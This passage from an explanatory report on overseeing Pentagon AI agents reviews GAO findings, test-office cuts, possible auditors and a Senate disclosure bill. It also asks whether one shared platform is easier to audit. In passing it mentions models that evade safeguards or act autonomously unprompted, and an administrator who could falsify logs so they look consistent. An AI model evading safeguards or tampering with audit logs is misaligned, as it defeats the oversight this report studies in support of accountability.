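Creating a committee seems to have been easier than ensuring that someone monitors the system. The four organisations that had identified no operational risks may have had harmless systems, or may not have looked for risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey also predates the launch of Agent Designer and Agent Network, so it is better evidence of the department's habits than of its current agents.

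An earlier GAO report, from June 2026, concerns the Pentagon's independent test office, which judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes.

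In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although it was back up to 45 by September. Its full oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. Staff told GAO that they each now covered more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO identified a risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but did not confirm a case. The programmes cover weapons in general, not just AI, but the Senate's draft defence bill would also rely on this office to check AI systems.

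### The department's response

The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's October recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. GAO set no deadline and cannot impose one. In an earlier report, GAO had asked the Pentagon for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had sent nothing more.

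Officials defend the wider changes as a way to deliver equipment faster. In his memo on the test office, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the cuts would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. In a speech that November, he accepted more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a perfect system may die using a worse one. But it holds only if someone notices when a rushed system is worse than the equipment troops already have.

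In August 2025 the AI office also began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes a memo that presents the move as a way to drive AI adoption. Some analysts feared the department's AI work would be neglected as a result. The office's Andrew Mapes replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster and focus more on delivering capabilities. That answers the analysts' concern, but not the question of the office's independence. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI division's task was to accelerate adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. Staff with both duties may find it awkward to delay a popular system.

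### Who could do the auditing

The strongest auditor would have full access, be independent of the people under review, and be able to switch the system off, but no existing institution meets all three conditions.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Broad, including classified records | Partial: separate from commanders, but the president can dismiss the inspector general | None; makes recommendations |
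| Congress, with GAO | Reports, hearings and audits, much of it dependent on the department's cooperation | Outside the executive, though the majority party may not want to look | Congress can ban or defund it; GAO can only recommend |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties obtain or a judge orders disclosed | High | Can order a halt, but only in a case that someone brings |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Potentially the deepest, on terms set by contract | Depends on who pays them and who can edit their findings | None, unless a contract or law grants it |

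The Pentagon's inspector general could most easily read the strait records, but has so far looked mainly at paperwork. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* examined how the office governs AI. The inspector general concluded that the office needed to act to ensure effective governance, then limited the evaluation to strategy and policy, and said a later review might examine the AI products themselves.

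Congress has the most power, but it can act only on what it knows about. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon uses generative AI to draft the reports that Congress requires, which numbered about 1,400 in 2020. This may save a great deal of tedious work, but if a model drafts the report on its own failures, someone needs to check the draft against the logs.

Courts are the most independent of the four, but they act slowly and only when someone brings a case. Anthropic had the money and evidence to challenge its blacklisting, and in October it was still asking the full appeals court for a rehearing. The freighter's owner may not know there are grounds for a case.

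Evaluators who work alongside the staff could catch a problem as it happened. They could see whether anyone opens the port log, while an auditor who arrives three months later would have to infer it. Outside evaluation of any kind is still unusual. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents in their index. In a military headquarters, evaluators would also need security clearances, which the department could withdraw if it disliked their criticism. A sensible arrangement would let evaluators suspend one of the AI's permissions, such as writing to police files, until a named official overruled them in writing and sent a copy to Congress.

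Congress may also create a new investigative board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports on a November proposal that followed a series of technology outages, and on proposed safeguards for the federal government's AI agents. A standing board could build expertise as accident investigators do. It would help in the strait case only if it were allowed to investigate military systems and read classified logs.

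### Secrecy and the Senate bill on commercial models

The public has little information about military AI. GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt from submitting an AI inventory like the one in which Homeland Security listed ELITE.

Much of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who read the strait records would learn which messages the task force can intercept and how to fool the agents. But the department could publish some figures without revealing either, such as how many agents have access to targeting data, how long officers typically spend on an approval and how often they reject a recommendation. Cleared auditors could check those figures against the full logs.

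Secrecy also hampers people inside the department. In the GAO survey, a Marine Corps response said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the more dangerous uses are likely to be. An Air Force response said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, so even an inspector with every clearance might be unable to find out how a supplier had trained a model.

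A Senate bill from October 2026 would address some of this. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting rules for companies that have AI deals with the DOD worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their models, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

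The sponsors emphasise different dangers. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without sensible guardrails, while Banks wanted to stop adversaries from stealing it. The bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is closer to Banks's concern.

The disclosures would be useful, but companies would make them only to the Pentagon. Congress and the courts would not learn from them how the department had used a model. The seven-day deadline also starts only when the company finds that a problem is material, so the company could take a long time to decide. The $100 million threshold could exclude a small firm that supplies something as important as an orchestration layer.

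If a large supplier discovered that its model tends to dismiss evidence against its first conclusion, and reported this within the week, the Pentagon would have to find every agent that used the model and every decision the flaw might have affected. Without identifiers and logs, it could not act on most of the warning.

### Is one shared platform easier to audit?

Supporters of integration can argue that a single platform is simpler to audit because it can have one list of agents, one log format and one place to search. An inspector reviewing separate tools might need records from the navy, the police and the cyber team, each with its own rules and gaps. Staufer and colleagues offer some support, since almost all the agents in their index rely on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), which could let evaluators concentrate on a few models. They also warn that this reliance creates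 single points of failure.

Suppose a decision passes through five separate tools, each of which keeps a usable log 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An inspector will have all five logs only 59 per cent of the time. With a shared platform that keeps one equally reliable log, the inspector will have a complete record 90 per cent of the time. But the inspector will have no record at all 10 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 100,000 for the five separate tools.

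Investigators often discover that something is wrong when separate logs contradict one another. On a shared platform, one supplier may provide the agents, the log and the screen that displays it. One administrator may be able to change all three, in which case a false entry would look consistent everywhere.

"One platform" may also involve several companies. Agent Network combines technology from Palantir and Lumbra, and staff can add their own agents to a shared system. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar split in commercial agent builders, where the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. An inspector examining a single interface might need answers from three organisations.

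The claim is therefore right about searching for records but weaker about trusting them. A force can get most of the benefit of both searchable and trustworthy records if it uses the shared log for everyday audits and has the owners of important tools keep their own logs. In the strait, the satellite unit would record every request to move the satellite, and the police would record every change to their files. Neither would need access to the intercepted messages, and the task force's administrator could not alter either log.
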